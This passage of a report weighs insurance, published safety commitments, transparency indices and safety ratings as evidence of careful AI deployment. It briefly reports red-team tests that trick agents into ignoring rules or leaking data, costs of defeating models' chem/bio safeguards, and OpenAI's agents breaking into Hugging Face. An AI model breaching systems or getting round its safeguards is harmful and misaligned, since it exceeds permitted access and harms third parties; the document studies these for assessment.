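Other insurers sell policies that expressly cover AI. CFC has added AI cover to its intellectual property policy (Recamara, 2026, *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*). In November, Cowbell launched a separate policy for small firms that use AI agents (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). Fenwick describes such products as early and not yet widely adopted. Most insurers' wording still doesn't mention AI (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*), so many deployers will find out whether they are covered only when they make a claim.

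### AIUC-1

AIUC, an American start-up, combines a standard, testing and insurance for AI agents. Its standard, AIUC-1, sets requirements for security, safety, reliability, data and privacy, accountability and effects on society. An outside auditor checks a company's safeguards, and testers try to make its agent fail, for example by tricking it into ignoring its rules or leaking data. An underwriter can then use the results to decide whether to cover the agent and at what price. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reports that AIUC has raised $40 million.

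This design fixes a weakness of ordinary certificates, because an insurer that relies on a lenient test pays for the failures. It works less well if AIUC arranges the policy but another insurer bears the losses, because AIUC then risks its reputation and future business but not much of its own money.

An outsider rarely sees the premium an insurer charges, and the insurer can limit its losses without learning much about the agent. Neely, who advises companies on AI, therefore goes too far in arguing that "the premium becomes the audit". A company can also hold the certificate without buying the insurance, and a vendor's certificate is no evidence that its customers are careful.

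### Which answers went with fewer claims

Insurers have far more experience with hacking than with AI errors, so cyber insurance offers a better test of whether questionnaires predict losses. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan matched companies' answers to its security questionnaire with American claims from November 2020 to November 2021. For each question, its paper *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* divides the incident rate among companies that answered no by the rate among those that answered yes.

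| Security measure | Companies with it | Ratio | Incident rate with it | Incident rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure settings ("hardening") | 96% | 5.58 | 8% | 45% |
| Tools that manage administrator rights on individual computers | 35% | 2.92 | 4% | 12% |
| Advanced security software on each device | 82% | 2.23 | 8% | 18% |
| Target of fixing high-severity flaws within a week | 24% | 2.19 | 5% | 11% |
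| Yearly tests of staff with fake scam emails | 89% | 1.76 | 9% | 16% |

The incident rates in the table are calculated from Marsh McLennan's ratios and its overall rate of 9.6%. They show the same pattern as the invented figures for written policies and validation reports. Nearly every company had hardening tools, so answering yes lowers the estimated risk only from 9.6% to about 8%, while answering no raises it to 45%. Few companies aimed to fix high-severity flaws within a week, and answering yes there roughly halves the estimate.

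Requiring a second proof of identity at login, which many insurers treat as essential, did surprisingly badly. Companies that required it for administrators' accounts had slightly more incidents than those that didn't (a ratio of 0.85), as did companies that required it for sensitive data (0.84). Companies that required it for remote access had somewhat fewer incidents (1.25). Those that required it in all three cases did best, but their ratio was still only 1.44.

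Marsh McLennan's findings are correlations between companies' own answers and their claims. The study examined each measure separately, but a company with one good safeguard tends to have others, so the ratios can't be multiplied together. The study also counted incidents that companies reported to their insurers but that caused no insured loss, and companies with good monitoring probably report more of these.

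Companies also buy security after an attack, which can make safeguards look harmful. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, used a statistical method designed to remove this effect from survey data on Israeli firms. Six simple precautions, such as keeping software up to date, cut the share of firms suffering an attack from 80% to 42%, according to *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies.

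The review found that how a company implements a safeguard matters more than whether it has one. Marsh McLennan's later *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) supports this, finding that each additional 25% of computers with security software was associated with a further 10% fall in the likelihood of a breach. An AI questionnaire should therefore ask what share of systems the deployer has tested locally in the past year, instead of whether it tests them.

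The specific security measures may not carry over to AI. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* that, according to Erin Kenneally, standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally's company sells evidence to underwriters, so it gains if their old questions look inadequate. But many of those questions plausibly are inadequate, because a company can fix every security flaw within a day and still run a chatbot that invents refund rules.

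### Can underwriters tell the difference?

If some answers predict claims, a good underwriter could use them to tell careful companies from careless ones. The best test of whether underwriters do this is a study of American cyber policies sold through one large broker between 2019 and 2022, which *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) summarises.

Companies with past incidents or worse outside security ratings were more likely to buy insurance. Among those that wanted cover, the companies' own questionnaire answers predicted who got it. Outside ratings did not predict this or noticeably affect premiums, even though they help predict incidents. Insurers protected themselves mainly by capping cover, particularly for large companies. The study found no sign that companies became less careful after buying insurance.

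On this evidence, an outsider should not treat cyber cover as a sign of good security, and might even treat it as a slight sign of bad security. The data come from one broker, and usually only large insurers have access to the outside ratings, so other underwriters may do better or worse. *Monte Carlo methods to investigate how aggregated cyber* (2018) cites an earlier analysis in which only 33% of the American insurers considered information security when setting prices.

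Underwriters turn away some obviously bad applicants. Pain and Romanosky describe an airport that Allianz refused to cover because, among other failings, it managed its backups poorly and did not require a second proof of identity for remote access. A refusal like this is much more informative than an acceptance, but the refused company has no reason to publicise it.

Underwriters may not yet be asking the right questions about AI. *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, a report by Andrews for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes Panos Leledakis, who runs a training academy. He could not confirm that AI governance was "yet a standardized or decisive underwriting criterion", but said insurers were starting to consider whether a company has an AI policy, trains its staff, controls access to data and has people check what AI sends to clients. This is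 one practitioner's impression, and a careless deployer could easily claim to do most of these things.

### The limits of regulation by insurance

Some people hope insurers will make deployers more careful, much as fire insurers promoted sprinklers. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, on the OECD's AI blog, argues that insurers should make good risk management a condition of AI cover instead of excluding AI. Cyber insurance provides some support for this. In a 2024 survey that Pain and Romanosky cite, 76% of companies had spent more on security in order to apply for a policy, although the firm that ran the survey sells security products.

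Legal scholars have been more sceptical. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often have neither the incentive nor the ability to make their customers safer. An insurer can keep its premiums above its claims by charging more, covering less or excluding a risk altogether. If it pays for research into which safeguards work, competitors can copy the results.

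Discounts may also be too small to change behaviour. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* cites an estimate that a firewall costing $2,960 reduces losses by 80%. For a company with an expected loss of $2,550 a year, the firewall would save the insurer $2,040 a year, so even a discount equal to the whole saving would not cover the firewall's price in the first year.

Tom Baker and Sean Griffith found a similar problem with insurance for company directors. People in that market told them in interviews that insurers considered a company's governance when selling a policy but did little to monitor or improve it afterwards. *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (2017) notes that Griffith wanted the US securities regulator to make companies disclose details of their directors' insurance. Investors could then have inferred the underwriter's judgement from the price and limit, which they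 cannot do from a certificate.

### Why cover, or a lack of it, can mislead

Insurers have little data on AI losses. Suppose an insurer has covered 300 similar chatbot operators for a year without a claim. By the 3/n rule, it can conclude only that the yearly claim rate is probably below 1%. It cannot tell whether the rate is 0.9% or 0.1%, let alone which operators are risky, so its price will mostly reflect caution and competition.

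Insurers also worry about many customers failing at once. Lyons gives the example of a badly adjusted AI camera on a production line, which could pass thousands of faulty products before anybody noticed. An insurer that fears this may exclude generative AI from every policy it sells. Careful and careless deployers then have the same exclusion, so it doesn't help an outsider tell them apart (its likelihood ratio is 1). If the insurer added the exclusion for one deployer after reading that deployer's answers, it would be a bad sign. An outsider can ask the broker whether the exclusion is in the insurer's standard terms.

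Large companies may not need an outside insurer. Some set up a *captive*, an insurance company they own, and Fenwick suggests using captives to fill gaps in AI cover. A hospital group without AI insurance may be able to pay claims itself. If its insurance certificate comes from a captive, an independent underwriter may never have assessed the group.

A company's decision to buy cover is also ambiguous. Pain and Romanosky point out that some companies buy cyber insurance only because a customer's contract requires it. Others buy it because they expect losses. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 of 100 careful deployers and 60 of 100 careless ones apply for AI cover, and the insurer accepts every careful applicant. It would then have to reject more than 20 of the careless applicants for most insured deployers to be careful.

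| Careless applicants the insurer rejects | Careful deployers insured | Careless deployers insured | Chance that an insured deployer is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 40 | 30 | 57% |
| One in ten | 40 | 54 | 43% |

Careless organisations are more eager to apply for AI insurance, so having it is a sign of careful deployment only if insurers reject enough of them to compensate. Evidence from cyber insurance gives little reason to assume that they do.

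### Reading a policy

Suppose an American hardware chain runs a chatbot that advises customers on home repairs. A property company wants to recommend the chatbot to its tenants and asks about insurance. The chain sends a certificate showing $10 million of general liability cover.

The property company asks for the full policy and finds CG 40 47 among the endorsements, the pages that amend the standard wording. The insurer will pay if a customer trips over a pallet in a shop, but it will probably refuse if a tenant follows the chatbot's wiring instructions and the kitchen burns down. The chain might argue that a faulty cable caused the fire, but a court could take years to decide whether the damage arose out of AI. The $10 million of cover may therefore not apply to the risk the property company asked about.

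The chain then shows a separate AI policy with a limit of $1 million a year, including legal costs. Suppose the chatbot gives 2,000 customers the same wrong instructions and 1% of them have a fire costing $150,000, for a total of $3 million. If legal costs use up $300,000 of the limit, $700,000 remains for 20 households, or $35,000 each. The chain has to pay the rest itself, and it may not have enough money.

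The AI policy also requires the chain to tell the insurer before it changes the model behind the chatbot. The chain changed it in March and told nobody, so the insurer may not have to pay even the $1 million.

A certificate would have revealed none of these problems. An outsider should instead ask for:

- the clause that expressly covers AI losses, with its definition of AI and the kinds of harm it includes;
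- every exclusion and endorsement, in all the policies that might apply;
- the limit for each claim and for the whole year, the deductible, and whether legal costs reduce the limit, to compare with a plausible bad case;
- the conditions that could void the cover, with evidence that the deployer has met them;
- the signed application, with trade secrets removed if necessary;
- the name of the insurer that bears the losses, and whether the deployer owns it;
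- a written statement of whether any insurer has refused to cover the deployer's AI or added a special exclusion, and why.

Good insurance cover matters to anyone who might need compensation, but it proves little about how carefully the deployer uses AI. The insurance application and any refusals of cover are better evidence.

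## Published safety policies and the record of keeping them

Anyone can usually read a deployer's AI policy on its website, unlike its insurance application, but exaggerating in the policy carries less risk. Some published statements do limit what a deployer can do, and outsiders can learn to recognise them. Nearly all the research on whether organisations keep their promises about AI concerns developers, so it is only indirect evidence about deployers such as hospitals and employers.

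### Values, practices and commitments

A robotaxi operator might publish any of these invented statements:

| Kind of statement | Example | What could prove it false or broken |
|---|---|---|
| Values | "Safety is at the heart of everything we do." | Nothing |
| Practice | "We review every complaint about our cars' driving within a week." | The operator's own complaint records |
| Commitment | "From 1 March, if our cars illegally pass more than two stopped school buses in a month, our head of operations will take them off school routes within 24 hours. We will pay the school district $50,000 for each day we are late." | Footage from cameras on the buses |

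A careless operator can publish the first sentence as easily as a careful operator can. The second is useful if it is true, but outsiders can't see the records, and the operator could stop the practice at any time without breaking a promise.

The third sentence includes an actor (the head of operations), a threshold (more than two buses in a month), a date (1 March, with a 24-hour limit) and a consequence ($50,000 a day). The school district can also count the violations itself, as the Austin district did with Waymo.

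Suppose a month off the school routes costs $100,000 in fares. A careful operator crosses the threshold in one month out of 50, and a careless one in one month out of four. Keeping the promise costs the careful operator an average of $24,000 a year and the careless one $300,000. The careless operator could make the same promise and ignore it if there were no daily payment, but with the payment, ignoring it for 30 days would cost $1.5 million, far more than the $100,000 in fares it would save.

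It also matters who can change the promise. If it appears only on the operator's website, the operator can delete it as soon as it becomes hard to keep, but if it is in a contract with the school district, the district has to agree to any change.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House about safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

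The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The companies did worst on these promises:

| Promise | Result |
|---|---|
| Protect the weights of unreleased models from theft | Average of 17%; 11 companies scored zero |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Average of 34%; eight companies scored zero |
| Share safety information with governments | Two of 16 companies |
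| Empower trust and safety teams | Two of 16 companies |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | No company |

(The paper also gives 22.9% for the first average, but only 17% fits the individual scores it reports.)

A score of zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reasons to keep details of its model security private. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed two of the three security measures on the list, so the other companies could probably have disclosed more.

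Some high scores also mean little. The average for labelling AI-made sound and images was 92%, partly because half the companies made no models that produce either. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Wang and colleagues had no measure of what the companies would have done without the commitments, so the scores can't show that the commitments changed anything.

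Much of the trouble came from the wording. The companies promised to work on "advancing privacy" and "protecting children" but set no threshold, date or consequence. The first seven signatories also limited their promises to models more powerful than any then on the market.

These scores describe companies as they were two years ago. The commitments were supposed to last until regulation covered the same issues, which it now partly does. California and the EU require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, and New York will from January. The White House also obtained new promises from companies in an accord in September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a deliberately light-touch, one-page pact. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the six companies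 had already adopted several of the practices the accord recommends. Promising to continue them required little of the companies, so the signatures are weak evidence of care.

### The retreat from pause commitments

Some laboratories went further than the White House commitments and promised to stop work if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined levels of dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

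Anthropic dropped the pause commitment on 24 February 2026. It kept the safeguards it already had but moved some of the stricter ones it had planned, such as protection against theft by foreign governments, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change: its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and one company alone might be unable to achieve the safeguards needed for the most capable models. An executive also told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive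 safeguards or a pause. Any organisation that does the measuring for its own promises can face the same incentive.

According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's safety index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts". Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns.

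Critics argue that a promise is worthless if the company abandons it when it starts to matter. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi asks how far Anthropic broke its word by changing the policy. That depends partly on a footnote, which since October 2024 had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent ones. The commitment was therefore conditional, but Williams and Freund point out that many people thought it was binding and that Anthropic did not correct them.

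Williams and Freund nevertheless came to see the new policy fairly favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could pause and fall behind, leave the pledge in place and use the footnote to get around it, or drop the pledge and explain why. They preferred the third because they thought honesty about constraints was better than commitments that nobody would follow.

Both sides have a point, because they are judging different things. Anthropic changed its policy in public and gave its reasons, which is a good sign of candour. It also keeps every version of the policy online with the changes marked, including four more versions by July (Anthropic, 2026). But the critics are right about the value of the promise. A pledge that a company can withdraw when it becomes hard to keep doesn't distinguish careful companies from careless ones, because both can keep it while it is easy. Outsiders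 should therefore give little weight to any laboratory's promise to make a large sacrifice later, unless somebody else can enforce it.

The new policy replaces some of the old commitments with public goals, and Anthropic grades its own progress towards them. One goal was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for getting around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to attempt this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as completed on 6 October. The goal specified who would act, how to measure success and a deadline, so it is much easier to check than most of the 2023 promises. However, it set no fixed consequence for failure, and Anthropic judged the result itself.

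On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is better evidence than a promise to pause, because a company that holds back a product gives up sales. But Anthropic's shares jumped on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), so investors may not have expected the pause to cost much. The pause also applies only to releases, and Anthropic's chief executive, who argues for slowing down, still calls a pause in development infeasible and undesirable (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). To judge how much the pause means, an outsider would need to know what has to happen before it ends and who decides.

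### What developers disclose about their products

Policies describe what a company intends to do. Outsiders can also check what it has published about the products it already sells.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compiles public information on 30 widely used AI agents as of the end of 2025. Only four had a *system card*, a document describing a product's risks and tests, that covered the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A card for the underlying model is not enough, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions. The researchers found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about outside testing for 23.

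The index uses "None" when the researchers confirmed that something did not exist and "None found" when they found no public information about it. A developer that tested its agent for months and kept the results confidential would get the same "None found" as one that never tested it, so readers can't conclude from the index that 25 of the 30 agents were untested.

The researchers gave the developers four weeks to correct their entries. Fewer than a quarter replied, and only four sent substantive comments. A gap that a developer could have filled by email is a slightly worse sign than other gaps, although some companies may ignore emails from academics. A business that wants to use one of these agents can ask for the test results in confidence. Asking is particularly important for software that lets businesses build their own agents, because its makers often leave the safeguards to the customer.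 The business then has to test its own version, whatever the vendor has published.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Changes to the indicators and the list of companies may explain part of the fall, but some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously published. AI21 Labs, for example, no longer revealed how much computing power and energy it had used in training.

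The companies averaged 32% on the indicators about risks, and only three disclosed how well their safeguards worked. A customer of the other ten could read a list of protections without learning how often they fail. IBM scored 95 overall, so a company can disclose far more than most do. But the index measures openness, so a company could score well even if the results it published were bad. Companies that wrote their own reports for the index scored considerably higher, so a low score may partly reflect less effort in answering.

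### When companies keep their own codes

Older industries provide some evidence about which promises organisations keep. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), studied American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Sites that had formally committed to policing themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

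This suggests checking a deployer's record before relying on its promises. A hospital that has repeatedly broken patient-safety rules deserves less credit for a new AI policy than one with a good record, even if the policies are identical. The finding also fits the poor early results of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code.

A threshold and a date are not enough if nobody checks the result. Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu reported in *Nature Climate Change* in 2025 on 1,041 companies that had set targets for cutting carbon emissions by 2020. Of these, 88 (9%) missed the target, and another 320 (31%) stopped reporting on it. Companies had received better press coverage and environmental ratings when they announced their targets, but the press covered only three of the 88 failures, and the researchers found no significant stock market reaction to them.

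Few deployers will have a regulator checking every promise, but customers and journalists can check some of them. They can save a copy of the policy, note its deadlines and ask for the result when each one arrives. A public web archive may show whether the deployer has since quietly removed a promise.

### The price of a false claim

American authorities can punish false claims about AI under ordinary consumer-protection and securities law. The FTC brings the consumer cases, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) acts against companies that mislead investors.

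| Company | Claim | What the authority alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia and Global Predictions, investment advisers (SEC, 2024) | They used AI in their services | They had made false claims about that use | $400,000 in total |
| DoNotPay, a legal chatbot (FTC, 2024) | It could replace a human lawyer | It had not tested whether the chatbot performed as well as one | $193,000 |
| Evolv, a maker of AI security scanners (FTC, 2024) | The scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless items | It had overstated what they could do | Some schools could cancel their contracts |
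| Workado, a maker of software that detects AI-written text (FTC, 2025) | It was 98% accurate | An independent test put it at 53% on general text | No more accuracy claims without reliable evidence |

All five companies settled, so no court tested the allegations. The penalties were small, and the Texas case against Pieces Technologies ended without one. If one false claim in 100 led to a payment the size of DoNotPay's, each false claim would cost $1,930 on average. Losing customers could hurt a company much more, and individuals can face criminal charges. In 2025 federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. They alleged that the founder had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases, when workers were making them by hand.

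These cases concerned claims that somebody could check. A regulator would struggle to disprove a company's claim that safety is at the heart of everything it does. Specific claims are therefore riskier for a company that can't support them, which makes them better evidence of care. Because of that risk, lawyers may advise even a careful deployer to stay vague, so a vague policy is only weak evidence of carelessness.

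The largest AI developers also risk a fine under California's SB 53 if they break their own published frameworks, but the law may not cover every safety policy they publish. Anthropic, for example, meets its legal duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so breaking its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy might not lead to a fine.

A customer can write the vendor's claim into the contract without waiting for a regulator, and include a test to measure it and a refund if the product falls short. A vendor that advertises 98% accuracy but refuses to put any figure in the contract probably doubts its own claim.

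## Safety ratings and how well they predict outcomes

Several organisations compare AI companies' policies, test results and incidents and publish a score, since few customers have time to do this themselves. These ratings cover developers and their models, but nobody seems to publish a comparable rating of the hospitals and employers that use AI.

### How the AI Safety Index works

Building a composite rating involves choosing what to measure, gathering evidence, scoring it and combining the scores. The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses 37 indicators in six domains, including results on safety benchmarks and whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws. The institute's staff collected public evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and gave the review panel of seven outside experts this evidence and the answers to the April survey.

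The experts graded the domains they knew about, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Current Harms grade | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | Yes |
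| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | C- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | C- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The letters can exaggerate small differences. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI dropped to a C when its score fell from 2.31 in December 2025 to 2.28. (One passage of the institute's report still gives it a C+.)

The total also depends on how the domains are weighted. Each counts for a sixth, so plans for controlling AI that could surpass humans count as much as Current Harms, which covers benchmark results, privacy, incidents and military use. A hospital choosing a chatbot would probably care more about Current Harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta. Within each domain, the experts could weight the indicators as they liked. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much the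 experts disagreed.

The institute acknowledges that it must assume companies report truthfully, and that it struggles to distinguish poor safety from poor disclosure. It also says that benchmarks miss many real harms. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a call to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which measures the company's politics better than its care.

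### Companies that did not answer

The four companies that did not return the survey have the four lowest scores, partly because answering it is one of the ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain. If the experts weighted those indicators equally, going from an F to an A on this one would add 4/(10 × 6), or about 0.07 points, to a company's overall score. That would have lifted xAI from an F to a D- but hardly narrowed the gap with Anthropic.

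When a company doesn't answer, the experts also have less evidence, and they treated missing evidence in different ways. On governance, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Others noted that there were no reports of these companies retaliating against whistleblowers.

An F can have very different causes. xAI got an F for Current Harms because of reports that people used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of real people, including minors. DeepSeek got an F for Safety Frameworks mainly because it has not published one. An outsider should look up the reasons before treating the two grades as equally bad.

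### SaferAI's scores for safety frameworks

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, rates only companies' published safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies from 0 to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment earned more than a phrase like "we may consider". They published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can dispute any of them.

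The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. These scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. A company that combined the best provisions from all 12 companies, criterion by criterion, would still score only 54%. But that is three times the median, so most companies could score much higher by copying provisions that others have already written.

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had promised, not whether the promises were kept or were any good. A company could earn credit for defining a danger threshold even if it set the threshold far too high. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing its test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document where developers usually report them. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, but readers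 may want to check G42's scores with particular care. Anthropic's 34% is out of date because it is for the policy the company had before it dropped its pause commitment.

### Why raters disagree

SaferAI gave Meta and Google DeepMind almost the same score, 21% and 20%. Two other ratings put Google DeepMind well ahead: the AI Safety Index by 2.01 to 1.32, and AI Lab Watch by 20% to 5%. According to Stelling and colleagues, Meta's framework describes in more detail how its models could cause harm and how it will monitor them after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording. The AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch also used evidence from outside the frameworks, such as safety research.

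The index's grades support this explanation. In its Safety Frameworks domain, which uses indicators developed by SaferAI, Google DeepMind got a C and Meta a C-. The gap was a full point or more in four of the other five domains. The raters were therefore mostly measuring different things. The small remaining disagreement could come from the experts' judgement, or from changes the companies made to their frameworks between the two ratings.

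Investors have a similar problem with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six raters' scores for the same 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of raters averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. At the average, one rater's scores account for only about 29% of the variation in another's. Credit ratings, by contrast, have a correlation of 0.99. Credit raters all estimate whether a borrower will default, whereas ESG raters and AI safety raters have no agreed outcome to predict.

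Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories to find out where the disagreement came from:

- **Measurement (56%).** Raters assessed the same thing with different indicators. One might judge how a company treats its workers by staff turnover, and another by the number of lawsuits.
- **Scope (38%).** One rater included a topic, such as lobbying, that another left out.
- **Weight (6%).** Raters attached different importance to the same topic.

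Agreeing on weights would therefore do little to reduce disagreement between raters. Covering the same topics would remove their differences over scope, but most of the disagreement would remain. Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect, in which a company that did well in one category tended to get higher scores from the same rater in the others. This accounted for 15% of the variation in category scores. The AI Safety Index could have the same problem, since a reviewer who admires a laboratory's research might also be generous about its governance. Outsiders can't check for this without seeing each reviewer's grades.

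Some newer ratings are based on tests of the models themselves, and they sometimes differ from the index. The July edition of *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), from the security company F5, gave Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model a score of 81 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 78, although OpenAI has a far higher grade than Alibaba in the index. GPT-5.5 had scored only 65 in the previous edition, a month earlier.

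Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes another rating, which measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It leaves out bias for now, because the right response is often a matter of judgement. An employer choosing a model to rank CVs therefore couldn't use the rating to check for bias, the harm that matters most to applicants.

### Have high grades gone with better outcomes?

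Nobody seems to have formally tested whether AI safety grades predict later harm. The closest thing to an independent check came in July 2026, when the non-profit FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably defeat four leading models' safeguards against helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

| Model | Developer's score in the index | Estimated cost of defeating the safeguards |
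|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.66 (Anthropic) | Over $14,000; no reliable method found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.28 (OpenAI) | Over $14,000; no reliable method found |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.01 (Google DeepMind) | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.65 (xAI) | $58 |

The two companies with the highest grades also had the two strongest sets of safeguards, but with only four companies, there was a one-in-six chance of this happening by luck. The gaps between the companies' grades also didn't match the gaps between their safeguards. Google DeepMind was close behind OpenAI in the index and far ahead of xAI, but its model's safeguards were much closer in strength to xAI's than to OpenAI's. FAR.AI cautions that it tested only some of the possible attacks, so even the two strongest models may have weaknesses it did not find.

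Incidents also don't clearly show whether ratings predict outcomes. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute ranked xAI fourth of eight companies. By early 2026, people were using xAI's Grok to make sexual images of real people on a large scale. xAI's overall rank was a poor guide to this, but its grade for Current Harms was already an F.

OpenAI came second in the summer edition, which was published the same month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The institute had stopped collecting evidence about six weeks before the attack. OpenAI's grade gave no hint of trouble, but the written comments came closer to a warning. They described how outside testers had finished only after OpenAI's staff were already using the model widely, and included a recommendation that the company assess such risks earlier. In both cases, the details behind the overall grade were more useful than the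 grade itself.

Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and so are the nine companies on the full list. With nine data points, a correlation between grades and outcomes would have to be at least about 0.67 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and few real relationships of this kind are that strong.

The products also change too quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public after the institute had stopped collecting evidence, so FAR.AI tested a newer model than the one the experts had considered.

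As with the crash counts for Waymo and Tesla, a company with far more users may have more incidents even if it is more careful. Journalists and lawyers also watch large companies more closely. Finally, the summer index counts past incidents as one of its indicators, so comparing its grades with those incidents would be partly circular.

### Security ratings and later breaches

Computer security is a better test, because thousands of organisations have security ratings and many later suffer a breach. Firms such as Bitsight rate organisations from outside, using signs like spam or malicious traffic coming from their networks.

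*The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches* (Choi and Johnson, 2021) compared Bitsight's ratings with the breaches that American hospitals reported between 2014 and 2019. It covered 257 hospitals that had a breach and 331 similar ones that did not, and used only ratings from before each breach. Each extra point on Bitsight's 250-to-900 scale was associated with 0.6% lower odds of a breach, so a rating 100 points higher was associated with about 45% lower odds. The analysis compared each hospital with itself over time, so fixed differences such as size or location can't explain the result.

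Choi and Johnson also estimated that a hospital rated 400 or lower had at least a 38% chance of a breach each year. That figure is far too high for hospitals in general, because the study used a sample deliberately chosen so that almost half the hospitals had a breach. It is also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5% to 74% at a rating of 400. The ratings take past breaches into account, so some of their predictive power may come from those breaches rather than current security. Johnson once advised Bitsight and held options in the company, but Bitsight did not fund the study.

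Bitsight's own paper, *From the Server Room to the Board Room*, examined a sample of 27,458 companies. Those rated 400 or below were more than five times as likely to have a publicly disclosed breach as those rated 700 or above. Bitsight also reports that Marsh McLennan found a clear correlation between Bitsight's ratings and security incidents.

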